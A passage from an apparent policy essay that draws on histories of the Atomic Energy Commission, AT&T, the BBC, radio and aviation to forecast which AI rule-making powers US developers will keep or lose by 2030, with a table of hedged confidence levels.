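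Another objection, from an opinion piece summarised by OODA Loop, is that the Atomic Energy Commission put weapons first and so deprived consumers of almost free electricity. The commission did put weapons first, but utilities were reluctant to build costly nuclear plants, which suggests that almost free electricity was never close to being achieved.

The histories suggest a different worry, which is that ownership can change while the people who apply the rules stay in place, as at AT&T under Burleson and the BBC under Reith. A public OpenAI would probably employ many of the same researchers, who would know far more than their overseers. Schneier and Sanders rely on Congress to supervise these researchers, yet the Atomic Energy Commission hid worrying test results from the congressional committee that oversaw it. A public laboratory would need a separate regulator at least as much as a private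 one.

Partial ownership has the opposite problem. *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* warns that a government with shares in AI companies would profit from weak rules, a conflict much like the Atomic Energy Commission's.

### What developers are likely to keep and lose

The five histories suggest the order in which developers will lose powers better than they suggest the dates. Officials find it easiest to take a power when they can see it being used, when one company holds it and when existing law gives them a basis to act. They struggle to take over decisions that are made inside a company and need its engineers' knowledge.

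| Kind of rule | Likely position in the United States in 2030 | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| When the most capable closed models go on sale | Officials can delay or block a release | High |
| Reporting serious incidents | Governments set the duty and the deadline | High |
| Military and intelligence use | The government sets the terms or changes supplier | Fairly high |
| Technical methods and standards | Developers' engineers draft most of them | Fairly high |
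| Safety frameworks and tests | Developers write them, the state lists the subjects and punishes breaches, and outsiders check more of the results | Moderate |
| What ordinary customers may do with a model | Developers decide, under growing pressure from courts | Moderate |
| Training and use inside the company | Developers decide unless a serious accident changes the law | Low |

Confidence is highest for releases and incident reports because the change has already begun. A court could still rule that the government has exceeded its powers, as one ruled that Hoover had in 1926. But Congress gave the government firmer control over radio within a year of that ruling, and public concern about AI makes a similar response plausible.

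Aviation is the closest precedent for AI safety frameworks and tests. Officials who cannot judge every technical choice will probably rely on the developers' staff to help, and the main dispute will be over whether those staff can speak freely. If regulators get good AI tools of their own, developers could lose the power this reliance gives them sooner than aircraft makers did.

Control over the rules on training is the hardest to forecast. A regulator may learn of a risk inside a company only afterwards, but several leading developers now favour limits, and some bills in Congress would impose them. One accident that killed many people could also change the law within months.

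A federal statute by the end of 2030 looks about as likely as not. Four of the historical intervals were longer than the time that has already passed for AI, and two of those four had ended by the eighth year. Democratic majorities and several draft bills raise the chance, but a president who prefers voluntary rules can use his veto until January 2029. Five related cases cannot justify a more precise estimate.
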